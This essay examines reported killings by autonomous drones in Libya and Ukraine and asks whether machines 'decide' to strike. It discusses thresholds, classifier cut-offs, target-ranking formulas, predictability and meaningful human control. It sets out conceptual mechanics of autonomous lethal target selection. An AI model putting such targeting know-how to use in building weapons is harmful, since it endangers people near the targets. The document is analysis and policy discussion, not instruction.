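The ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the deputy defence minister also thinks a human should make the final decision, although AI could make it easier. Some accounts describe a legal ban, but they differ on what it covers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That cannot be quite right, since the ministry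 has been testing and buying AI for that stage. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives a more plausible version, in which a person must verify the target before the drone strikes.

Ukraine may also be making exceptions. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. The article adds that nobody has reported deaths from these tests. The ministry's statement would still be true if the human had chosen only a class of target, such as any truck on a certain road.

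### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported the following year that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter of about 7 kg that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

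Many news outlets reported this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone. The panel's wording does not support that:

- Because of the "or", the passage does not establish whether a Kargu-2 or another drone struck any particular convoy.
- "Remotely engaged" suggests that people were controlling at least some of the drones.
- A capability to attack without a link is not evidence that crews used it, since the same drone can also fly under an operator's control.
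- The passage does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Deaths among retreating troops are likely, but other drones were attacking them too.

The panel was probably vague because its job was to monitor an arms embargo. It mainly needed to show that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, and photographs of a wreck were good evidence of that. It had little reason to establish which mode a crew had used.

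Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the Kargu's maker, STM, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He said the company uses AI for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. STM had an obvious interest in denying the headlines about its drone, and also in making the drone sound advanced in marketing that promoted autonomous operation, so neither the denial nor the marketing settles how crews used it in Libya.

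Other experts doubted that the event was new even if it had happened as reported. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought the new element was the UN panel's use of the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Armies had used loitering munitions for years, and Harpy could find radars by itself long before 2020. Jack McDonald of King's College London said people have long disagreed over whether to call loitering munitions autonomous weapons, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" keeps moving.

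The doubters are right about the technology, but a Kargu-2 that searched for trucks or soldiers would still have differed importantly from Harpy. Harpy searches for radar signals, which few civilian objects imitate. Identifying military vehicles or soldiers by camera is much harder. The evidence in the Libyan case is weak, however. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom notes that nobody has confirmed a death from autonomous use of the Kargu-2 there.

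### The test near Bakhmut

In the Ukrainian case, unlike the Libyan one, someone says he was involved. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about it at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. The magazine published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

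According to SOFX's summary of Kokhanovskyy's account, a crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar. The drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which their software looked for targets and attacked them. They sent back no video, and nobody could intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He described it as a single test that his side never repeated more widely.

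Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports this as two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. No footage shows any of the ten drones hitting anything, so the people who examined the scene inferred that the drones had killed the soldiers.

The strength of that inference depends on what the area looked like before the launch. This was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, so a crew might well have found bodies and a burnt-out truck there even without a test. Neither SOFX nor Niles mentions pictures from shortly before the launch showing the truck intact and the soldiers alive. Such pictures would have made the inference much stronger, though artillery or another unit's drones could still have struck during the same hour.

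It is also unclear what the software was trained to detect. Kokhanovskyy's phrase "everything it sees" cannot be literally true, because a recognition program detects only the categories it has learned. If those included people, the drones may have selected the two soldiers as targets. If they included only vehicles, a drone may have selected the truck, and the soldiers may have died because they were in or beside it. In that case the software, like Phalanx, would have selected an object rather than a person.

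Small Wars Journal treats the test as unconfirmed. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment to New Scientist. Glavcom reports that Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told the magazine that his unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and would like fewer restrictions on them ("I would love to operate without that restriction"), so he has a reason to advertise what they can do. But he was admitting to something that Ukrainian policy appears to forbid, at an event organised by Ukraine's embassy. He also claimed only a modest result, and if he had invented the test, he would probably have claimed a more impressive one.

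The date of the test is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and Niles place it in 2024, and Small Wars Journal puts it around the middle of that year. But SOFX and Glavcom also place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Russia captured Bakhmut in May 2023, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around the city took place that summer and autumn. By mid-2024, Ukrainian troops were defending Chasiv Yar against Russian attacks. Either Kokhanovskyy meant a local counterattack in 2024, or the test happened in 2023, about three years before he described it.

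The year's difference matters mainly for claims that this was the first case. New Scientist had already reported in October 2023 that another Ukrainian company, Saker, said its drones had attacked targets autonomously on a small scale.

Tom's Hardware calls Kokhanovskyy's interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI system has killed people at its sole discretion. The interview is more specific than the UN panel's paragraph. If his account is accurate, people died because software selected either them or their truck as a target. But the only evidence is his account of an attack that nobody watched.

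One academic consulted by New Scientist called the test a theft of human dignity. Another thought it must have shown that keeping humans involved works better militarily, since Ukraine did not continue. That is possible, but a ban, a shortage of suitable computers or a poor hit rate could also explain why nobody repeated it. The test used ten drones to hit two soldiers and a truck, which is not an especially good result.

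### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones, a cheap, small fixed-wing type, flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. None was transmitting radio signals. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One drone dived towards the station, hit the wall of an apartment building next to it and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

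The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. They concluded that no one was steering the drone and that its software had picked the final target, most likely the station's propane tanks. In their reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a particular petrol station, and as it approaches, the software searches for a type of object it was trained to recognise.

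The evidence for this comes in several pieces, and they support different parts of the conclusion.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drones | They could have been flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and image recognition | Software on board was processing pictures | It could have used them only for navigation |
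| Terrain images stored on the computer | The drone could find its way by comparing the ground with the images | Whether it also chose a target |
| Code listing the types of object to recognise and attack | The software could pick out a target by itself | Whether it did so on this flight |
| The impact on the apartment building | The drone missed the petrol station | What it was heading for |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* states that the absence of antennas would not by itself prove that a drone had selected a target, since it could have been following a programmed route. The code is therefore by far the most important evidence. Without it, the evidence would also fit a small, cheap cruise missile whose crew had chosen the exact point of impact. A drone bound for fixed coordinates has no need to recognise propane tanks, so the code makes area search the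 most natural explanation.

The specialists could read the code because the module was unencrypted. Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made the modules. This establishes that some Russian drones carried the computers. Without a published copy of the code, the public still depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists for what was stored on them.

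Accounts also differ on which drone the evidence came from. Meduza says the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, but it also reports that, according to officials, the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) refers to computers found in the wreckage of other drones. Rzeczpospolita says the two intact drones came from earlier attacks, whereas Meduza's wording suggests they came from the same attack.

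The code is direct evidence of what the drone that exploded could do only if it came from that drone. If it came from a similar one, investigators are assuming that both carried the same software. That is reasonable for drones of the same type flying together, but less so for drones recovered weeks apart, since Russia was still experimenting. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these systems in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian specialists had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July.

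Even the right drone's code would show only what its software could do. A flight log would show which objects the program actually detected and which one it steered towards. Meduza and The Insider mention terrain images and code but no log, which is presumably why the propane tanks are only the "likely" target.

The miss makes it harder to tell whether the drone had selected a target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. A drone steering towards tanks in its camera's view would normally have a clear line to them, although a fixed-wing aircraft turns wide and could clip something at the side. The drone may also have hit the building while it was still navigating, before its software had picked a target. In both cases a drone without a pilot would have killed three people, but their deaths would have resulted from the machine's selection only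 if it had already made one.

The Ukrainian account is still plausible. Its details are consistent, the hardware exists, and both armies have strong reasons to develop drones of this kind. Russia has probably been sending drones to Zaporizhzhia that pick their own final targets, though it is somewhat less certain that this drone had picked one when it crashed.

### What the operators chose at Zaporizhzhia

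Even if the Ukrainian reconstruction is correct in every detail, the people who launched the drone had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. A forecourt may be only about 50 metres across, so the software's choice between the propane tanks and the pumps would have moved the intended point of impact by a few tens of metres. People near the station were in danger either way, and exploding propane tanks might have killed more of them than the miss did.

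Hindustan Times describes the software's role more broadly, saying that the operators sent the drone to an area and left it to find something that matched a category. These descriptions are compatible if the area was the station and its surroundings, but they give different impressions of how much the operators left to the machine. According to Rzeczpospolita, local officials say the tests in the region have targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects. People chose these kinds of target when they trained the software and planned the route.

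The software had no reported instruction to attack people, and nothing suggests that it recognised any. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because it missed the object it was targeting, much as Timothy Kirtley died on the bridge of the Iwo Jima when a Phalanx gun fired at a falling drone.

The specialists describe the machine's role differently. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both are describing the same software. Whether matching an object to a class counts as a decision is a separate question from what the drone did.

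Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she says this holds if the findings are confirmed, and calls the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. Her claim is narrower than many of the headlines because it covers only civilians killed by Russian drones, so it does not conflict with Kokhanovskyy's account of a Ukrainian drone killing soldiers. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, likewise limits the "first" to deaths that Russia inflicted.

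Neither Meduza nor The Insider includes a Russian reply, so Ukraine is almost the only source for what the Russian weapon did. Ukrainian officials have good reasons to publicise the case, to embarrass Russia and to press for tighter controls on the chips. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, but the module costs from $249 and is easy to buy from resellers. Ukrainian intelligence reported finding another in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. Finding the same computer in several weapons makes it more plausible that Russia is pursuing image recognition widely, but it doesn't show that all these weapons choose their own targets.

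Drones of this kind also tend to leave little evidence behind. Small Wars Journal points out that without a link, there is no video feed or operator's log of the attack, and a drone that works properly blows up its own computer. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia code only because at least one module survived and the code was unencrypted, which Russia could easily change.

### The Hornet strikes

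The three reports have attracted attention because each seemed to be a first, but a much larger number of strikes may involve the same kind of selection. A defence source told Janes, the defence publisher, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in the three months to early September 2026, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and has a range of over 200 km.

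Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". Teslova (2026) reports his comments in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* and adds that recent attacks have hit supply vehicles. The software's training material included thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

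This sounds like area search, and supply vehicles usually have drivers. If only one Hornet in a hundred hit an occupied truck that its software had picked, that would be about 100 trucks in three months, far more than in the three better-known cases combined. However, no strike of this kind is as well documented as the one in Zaporizhzhia, and the figure of 10,000 comes from one unnamed source.

These strikes may still comply with Ukraine's policy if an operator with a working link confirms each vehicle before the Hornet dives, because a person would then be choosing from targets the drone proposes. The outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that the military will decide for each mission whether to use the automatic function of the guidance modules tested in September. If the military does the same with the Hornet, it could be that only some strikes have a person's approval.

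A source in Russia's security services told the state news agency Tass on 2 September that most Ukrainian drones now fly to their targets autonomously, though people still control some of those sent against the most valuable targets. Rozouvan presents this as Russian confirmation that Ukraine uses autonomously guided drones, but the source was describing drones that follow pre-programmed routes. A person can choose the target of such a drone before it launches.

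## Decision process and predictability as tests

Colonel Minaiev said that machines were deciding to strike Zaporizhzhia, while Vadym Kushnikov called the same drone a pre-programmed tool. One way to judge between these claims is to look at how a machine gets from a sensor reading to a strike. The decision looks more like the machine's own if it compares several possible actions and picks one than if it only checks a number against a limit. People also tend to treat surprising behavior as evidence of a decision, reasoning that a tool does what its maker expects.

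### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Engineers use three similar words for machines that run without someone at the controls. An *automatic* machine gives one fixed response to one trigger, like a smoke alarm or a land mine. An *automated* machine follows a longer set of programmed rules and acts on several readings. Phalanx, for example, runs on rules its designers wrote, from search to ceasing fire. An *autonomous* machine carries out a task unsupervised in surroundings that nobody could fully describe beforehand, so it has to work out from its sensors what is there and what to do next.

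These are differences of degree, with no agreed dividing line. The term "autonomous weapon" isn't limited to systems classed as autonomous either, since several of the main definitions cover Phalanx in automatic mode even though its computer is only automated.

Engineers can treat autonomy as an adjustable setting. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a technical article by Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI software for drones, explains that users can combine the company's modules to give a drone more or less autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement.

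In the philosophical sense, nobody can set a person's autonomy from outside. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant held that people are autonomous when they act on principles they give themselves. Suppose a soldier loses radio contact with his commander. He is now more autonomous by an engineer's standard, because he is working without supervision. His autonomy in Kant's sense hasn't changed, because he could already have refused an order that came over the radio.

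Engineers use "autonomous" to describe how little supervision a machine needs, because that affects the choice of radio, computer and crew. Philosophers use it to describe whether an agent acts on its own principles, because that bears on who is answerable for the action. A drone without a radio link can be fully autonomous in the engineering sense even if every standard it applies comes from somebody else.

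### A fixed threshold

Imagine a simplified Phalanx with only two tests. Its radar measures an object's speed $v$ and the angle $\alpha$ between the object's path and the line to the ship. The gun fires if

$$v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha \le \alpha_{\max}$$

The computer represents only a moving point with a speed and a heading. It checks each number against a limit someone has set and never compares courses of action.

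If the gun's lower speed limit is 150 metres a second, it fires at an aircraft approaching at 175. If the limit is 200, it doesn't fire, because the aircraft is too slow to count as a target, not because the gun considered shooting and decided against it. Whoever set the limit determined the outcome, perhaps without thinking about aircraft at all.

### A trained classifier with a cut-off

An image classifier, like the one Ukrainian specialists say they found on the Russian drones, starts from much richer information:

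1. The camera produces a frame, which is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour.
2. A neural network combines these numbers using millions of others, called weights. During training, a program adjusted the weights until the network's answers mostly matched the labels that people had given to example pictures.
3. For each part of the frame that may contain an object, the network produces a class, such as "truck", and a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1.
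4. The drone strikes if the class is on its target list and $p$ is at least as high as a cut-off, $\tau$.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which a quadcopter approaches a target on a test range. The screen shows a military vehicle's designation and an identification probability of 89%, and the drone fires automatically. A drone would attack that vehicle with a cut-off of 85% but not with a cut-off of 90%.

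The network compares possible labels for the object (truck, launcher, background), not actions the drone could take. Step 4, another fixed threshold, determines whether the drone strikes.

Someone could reach that threshold by weighing a strike against holding fire. Let $B$ be the benefit of hitting a correct target and $C$ the cost of hitting a wrong one, both measured against doing nothing. A strike is worth making on average if $pB - (1-p)C > 0$, which means

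$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

A cut-off of 0.9 therefore implies that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good. The engineer who set it may never have thought about it in those terms, but if anyone weighed those outcomes, a person did so before the flight. The drone only applies the cut-off, which is the same whether the object it may have misidentified is an abandoned lorry or a full bus.

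The formula also assumes that $p$ is a real probability, meaning that the network correctly identifies about 89% of the objects it scores at 89%. Even if that holds in testing, it may not hold elsewhere. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*.

### The ALMA drone and its ranked list

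In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a project of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout supplied the onboard AI. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

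TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout and did not intervene. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its announcement about the event.

It is unclear how much the drone chose. Tom's Hardware reports that people set its parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, and TecnoAndroid says the drone gave priority to the most valuable target the mission provided for. If the crew had already ranked that type of vehicle highest, the drone only had to find and recognise one. It would still have picked out the individual vehicle, as Harpy picks out a radar, but people would have decided what counted as valuable.

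Scaleout's technical article explains this kind of ranking in more detail. It describes another strike demonstration, at −18 °C in Karlskoga, where the target types were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. That list doesn't include an engineering vehicle, which supports Tom's Hardware's view that this was a separate test, though the company probably used a similar ranking method in both.

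The drone in Karlskoga first classified objects much as above. It then estimated where they were from how large they looked. If a vehicle is really $H$ metres tall and appears $h$ pixels tall, its distance is roughly

$$d = \frac{fH}{h}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software takes $H$ from what it knows about each class of target, so a mistake about what an object is also becomes a mistake about where it is. If it took a two-metre van for a three-metre launcher, it would place the van 50% too far away.

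Next, the software gave every detected object a score from a weighted formula. Its inputs can include the object's class, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the network is. A simple invented version would be

$$S = av + bp$$

where $v$ is the value assigned to that class of target, $p$ is the network's confidence, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Suppose the drone sees a radar vehicle with $v = 0.9$ and $p = 0.70$, and a command vehicle with $v = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the radar vehicle scores 0.82 and the command vehicle 0.74, so the drone pursues the radar vehicle. If someone swaps the two weights, the scores become 0.78 and 0.81, and it pursues the command vehicle.

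The Karlskoga system compared several targets and updated the list continuously, so it could switch to a better one that came into view during the flight. If the chosen target disappeared, the drone flew to the target's last known position and searched for it again. This process was much more complex than a single check on speed and heading.

But every entry on the list is a target, so if there is only one, it ranks first. According to the published description, the drone can give up on a target when the evidence gets too old or too weak, and it must recognise a lost target with enough confidence before it resumes the attack. These checks concern only whether the object is there and is the right one, and none gives the drone a reason to spare it.

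An engineer could add "do not strike" to the list with a fixed score, such as 0.8. The drone would then attack only objects that scored higher, so the new score would act as another cut-off. For a real comparison, the score for "do not strike" would have to depend on the consequences of the strike, for example by rising when people are near the vehicle. The third depot gate did something like this before it closed on the watchman, but nothing in Scaleout's description suggests that its drone does.

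| Process | What it represents | What it compares | When it does not strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A moving point with a speed and a heading | Each number with a limit | When a number falls outside the limits |
| Classifier with a cut-off | Objects in a picture, with a class and a confidence for each | Possible classes, then the confidence with a cut-off | When no target class scores high enough |
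| Ranked list | Several classified objects with positions and priorities | Targets with one another | When it has no target left that passes its checks |

Comparing more possible targets does not by itself make a strike more of a machine's own decision to harm. Adding a hundred vehicles to the list would make the ranking harder to compute, but it would not give the machine the option not to strike, which is what matters for a rule against harm.

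### Predicting the pattern and predicting the single act

Suppose a classifier is right about 98 objects in every 100, and a drone force uses it on 500 objects. The expected number of errors is $500 \times 0.02 = 10$. If the errors are independent of one another, their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.1$$

so the total will usually fall between about 4 and 16. The chance of no errors at all is $0.98^{500}$, or roughly 1 in 24,000. The force can therefore be almost certain that the classifier will make mistakes, and fairly sure how many, but nobody can say beforehand which objects it will get wrong. The confidence scores help a little, since errors should be commoner among the low ones, but some objects with high scores will also be misidentified.

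How many of these errors lead to a wrong strike depends on how many of the 500 objects are tanks. If only 20 are tanks and the classifier is 98% accurate on both tanks and other objects, it will correctly flag about 20 tanks and wrongly flag about 10 other objects. About a third of the strikes would then hit something other than a tank.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) calls such failures "known unknowns", which is also the title of its 2021 report on the data that autonomous military systems depend on. In its summary, UNIDIR (2021) describes failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate" and warns that these systems cannot always be expected to do as well in real use as in testing. Even the figure of ten is therefore doubtful. If fog or a new camouflage pattern cut accuracy to 90%, there would be about 50 errors, and they would probably come in clusters,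 because the same fog would affect every picture taken that morning.

Nobody can foresee the classifier's individual errors, because nobody knows which frames the camera will capture and nobody has run the network on them. This does not mean that the classifier has any freedom. Given exactly the same frame, the same network normally produces the same answer, and Scaleout wants its detection software to be deterministic in this way.

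### Predictable for the designer or for the operator

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. The designers of Phalanx could have worked out from its rules that it might fire again at a damaged drone falling towards the sea. The crew of the El Paso may not have expected it to do so with the Iwo Jima in the line of fire. The operator of a drone that searches for vehicles may know more than its designer about a particular flight, such as whether a nearby farm has machinery that looks like a launcher.

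Frequent updates make a drone's behavior harder for both operators and designers to predict. Scaleout's system can train models on data that units gather in the field, combine the results and send a new version to a whole drone swarm without manual intervention. Hellander wants to release several versions within a single day or operation. This could reduce errors in unfamiliar surroundings, but what an operator learned in the morning about the drone's tendency to confuse things might be wrong by the afternoon. The designers might not have seen the new data.

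There may be a general trade-off between resilience and predictability. Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable* argues that programs built from explicit rules behave predictably but fail on problems their programmers did not prepare for, while programs trained on messy real-world data are more resilient but less predictable. The comparison between Phalanx and the classifier fits this fairly well, since Phalanx cannot learn to recognise a passenger plane but its few limits are easy to read.

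### Unpredictable and inexplicable

An act can be hard to predict without being hard to explain. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements, so an AI system should both do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand.

The USS Jarrett's crew presumably did not expect their Phalanx to fire towards the battleship Missouri, but the burst could be explained afterwards by the chaff and the gun's mode, even if the details remain disputed. A classifier can be predictable but hard to explain. If tests show that it labels every blue tractor a tank, its operators can predict how it will label the next one, but they may have no idea why, because the computation is spread across millions of weights.

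Each problem needs a different remedy. More testing would help operators predict the classifier's behaviour but would not explain it. A record of the gun's radar data would help explain a burst afterwards, though it would not have warned anyone. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes that the law require autonomous weapons to be explicable, partly so that people can judge responsibility after harm occurs. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the related legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its outcome.

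The difficulty does not show in either case that the machine made its own decision. People find the tractor error mysterious because the calculation is too large to follow, but a smaller network could make the same error for an obvious reason.

### A robot that may or may not prick your finger

In 2016, the American artist and roboticist Alexander Reben built a machine well suited to testing the link between unpredictability and decision. When its sensor detects a finger under the needle at the end of its arm, the machine sometimes pricks the finger and sometimes doesn't. It cost about $200 and had drawn blood from about half a dozen people by the time NDTV published *This robot chose to injure the man who built it*.

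Reben claims that his robot is the first "to autonomously and intentionally break Asimov's first law". He told WGBH's *A Robot That Harms* (2016) that it makes a decision he cannot predict, which in his view sets it apart from older devices. According to the security company Sophos's news site, he says that a land mine makes no decision because it always goes off when someone steps on it, and that a radar-operated gun is basically the same.

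Accounts differ on how the robot decides whether to prick. CIO says a random algorithm decides, whereas WGBH calls the robot's behaviour unpredictable but not random. Futurism's *Scientists Created a Robot that Randomly, and Intentionally, Hurts People* reports that the robot uses no machine learning, that the odds of a prick are not 50:50, and that Reben does not know what they are.

A very small program could fit Reben's description. Start with a number from 0 to 15. For each new finger, multiply the number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16:

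$$x_{n+1} = (5x_n + 3) \bmod 16$$

In this example, the robot pricks a visitor's finger whenever the result is below 6. Starting from 7, the first six results are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5, so it pricks only the second and sixth visitors. The process is not random, and over a full cycle the robot pricks 6 fingers in 16. If the robot takes its starting number from a clock, its maker cannot say what it will do next, and if the clock also sets the cut-off, he does not know the odds either.

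This is only an illustration, and Reben's actual program may be different. But the illustration meets his description without using any information about what a needle does, or about the person except that a finger is present.

Reben has a point about the land mine. His robot can detect part of a person, which Phalanx cannot, and it has "do not prick" as a regular outcome. In that respect it comes closer to a breach by choice than the ALMA drone. But it doesn't weigh any reasons for or against pricking. If a navy added a coin toss to Phalanx so that it fired at only half of the objects that passed its tests, the gun would become less predictable and much less useful, but it would be odd to say that it had started making decisions.

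Paul Ducklin, commenting under the Sophos article, similarly objects that a truly unpredictable outcome must be random, and so is not a decision in the sense Reben intends. That goes slightly too far, because the small program above is unpredictable to its maker without being random. His stronger objection is that Reben built the robot so that it could hurt people, so it did not depart from any rule when it did. A rule against harming humans would forbid the pricks, but the robot had no such rule built in.

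### Reliable people and the case for predictability

Unpredictability is not necessary for a decision either. If a customer brings a prescription for ten times the safe dose to a pharmacist who has worked in the same shop for 30 years, her colleagues know she will refuse to fill it. They know this because she understands what the dose would do and cares about not killing her customers. Her refusal is as much her decision as it would be if they had been unsure.

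Those who still think predictability matters can reply that the colleagues predict what she will do from her reasons, whereas an engineer predicts what Phalanx will do from its settings. If a machine's designers could have written down every output before switching it on, they have arguably made all its decisions for it. On this view, a machine can decide something only if its designers cannot fully predict the outcome.

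That seems more plausible for some machines than for others. The makers of a program that plays the board game Go usually cannot foresee its next move, because they would have to repeat its search through possible moves. The program's unpredictability comes from comparing alternatives, so it is some evidence that a comparison is taking place. The classifier's unpredictability comes mostly from not knowing what the camera will see, and that of Reben's robot need not involve any comparison. Examining the process directly is therefore better than inferring it from unpredictability.

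A better reply concerns whether the people who use the weapon can predict what it will do. The campaign group Article 36 wants to prohibit systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. It says operators need not be programmers, but a commander must know what fits the target profile, including objects the weapon is not meant to hit, and how the weapon will behave where it is used. Otherwise the commander cannot judge whether using it is lawful or right. This argument applies whether or not the machine decides anything. A strike that the commander can foresee follows from the commander's decision, and that connection weakens as the strike becomes harder for anyone to foresee.

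In the example of the 500 objects, a commander who knows the error rate can foresee about ten mistakes but not which objects they will involve. The commander has decided to accept those mistakes, so it is fair to ask whether the mission was worth them. But if one mistake is hitting a bakery van, the commander, like the guard at the depot, did not choose that van, and the classifier did not compare hitting it with leaving it alone.

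## The human in the loop

A commander who launches a drone that searches for its own targets never sees the civilian van it may hit. An operator who approves each strike sees some information about the target, such as a radar symbol, a score or a name, and armies usually treat the approval as proof that a person made the decision. That is sometimes fair, but an operator can also approve a strike without knowing what it will hit, or because training and orders have made any other response very unlikely.

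### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but its military doctrine said it was "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control means little unless it specifies how much control humans will have.

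The group wanted control over each attack and gave three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks", according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. This left it unclear what they wanted humans to control. For example, a Phalanx crew can switch the gun off or block it from firing in certain directions, so it can have good control over the weapon without controlling a particular burst.

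Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory that people are responsible for an act if it came from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. They extend this process to include machines and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and the relevant human reasons. A system tracks whether there are children at the target if it would report them whenever they were there and would not report them if they were absent. Getting the answer right once isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that seemed to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but was detecting the snow behind most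 of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon also has to track reasons, so if children are present and the people in charge would see that as a reason to hold fire, the attack must stop.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. This person need not be present during the strike. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

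An atrocity can meet both conditions. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon on a town, the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity here, because a system might track the reasons people actually act on or the reasons they ought to act on. The reasons people act on seem more useful for deciding whose act a strike was, since otherwise no deliberate crime would count as under human control.

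Control can also fail when everyone means well, if no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

### What to ask about an approval

For a particular strike, these ideas suggest asking what the person knew, how long they had, and whether refusal was realistic.

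The relevant knowledge includes how the machine makes mistakes. Suppose the guard at the depot approves each shot from the gun on the gate. If he sees a clear picture of the watchman and presses the button, he has decided to shoot the watchman. If the screen shows only a red square labelled "intruder", he has decided to shoot whatever the software labels an intruder. The extent to which the watchman's death was his decision then depends on what he knew about the software's mistakes.

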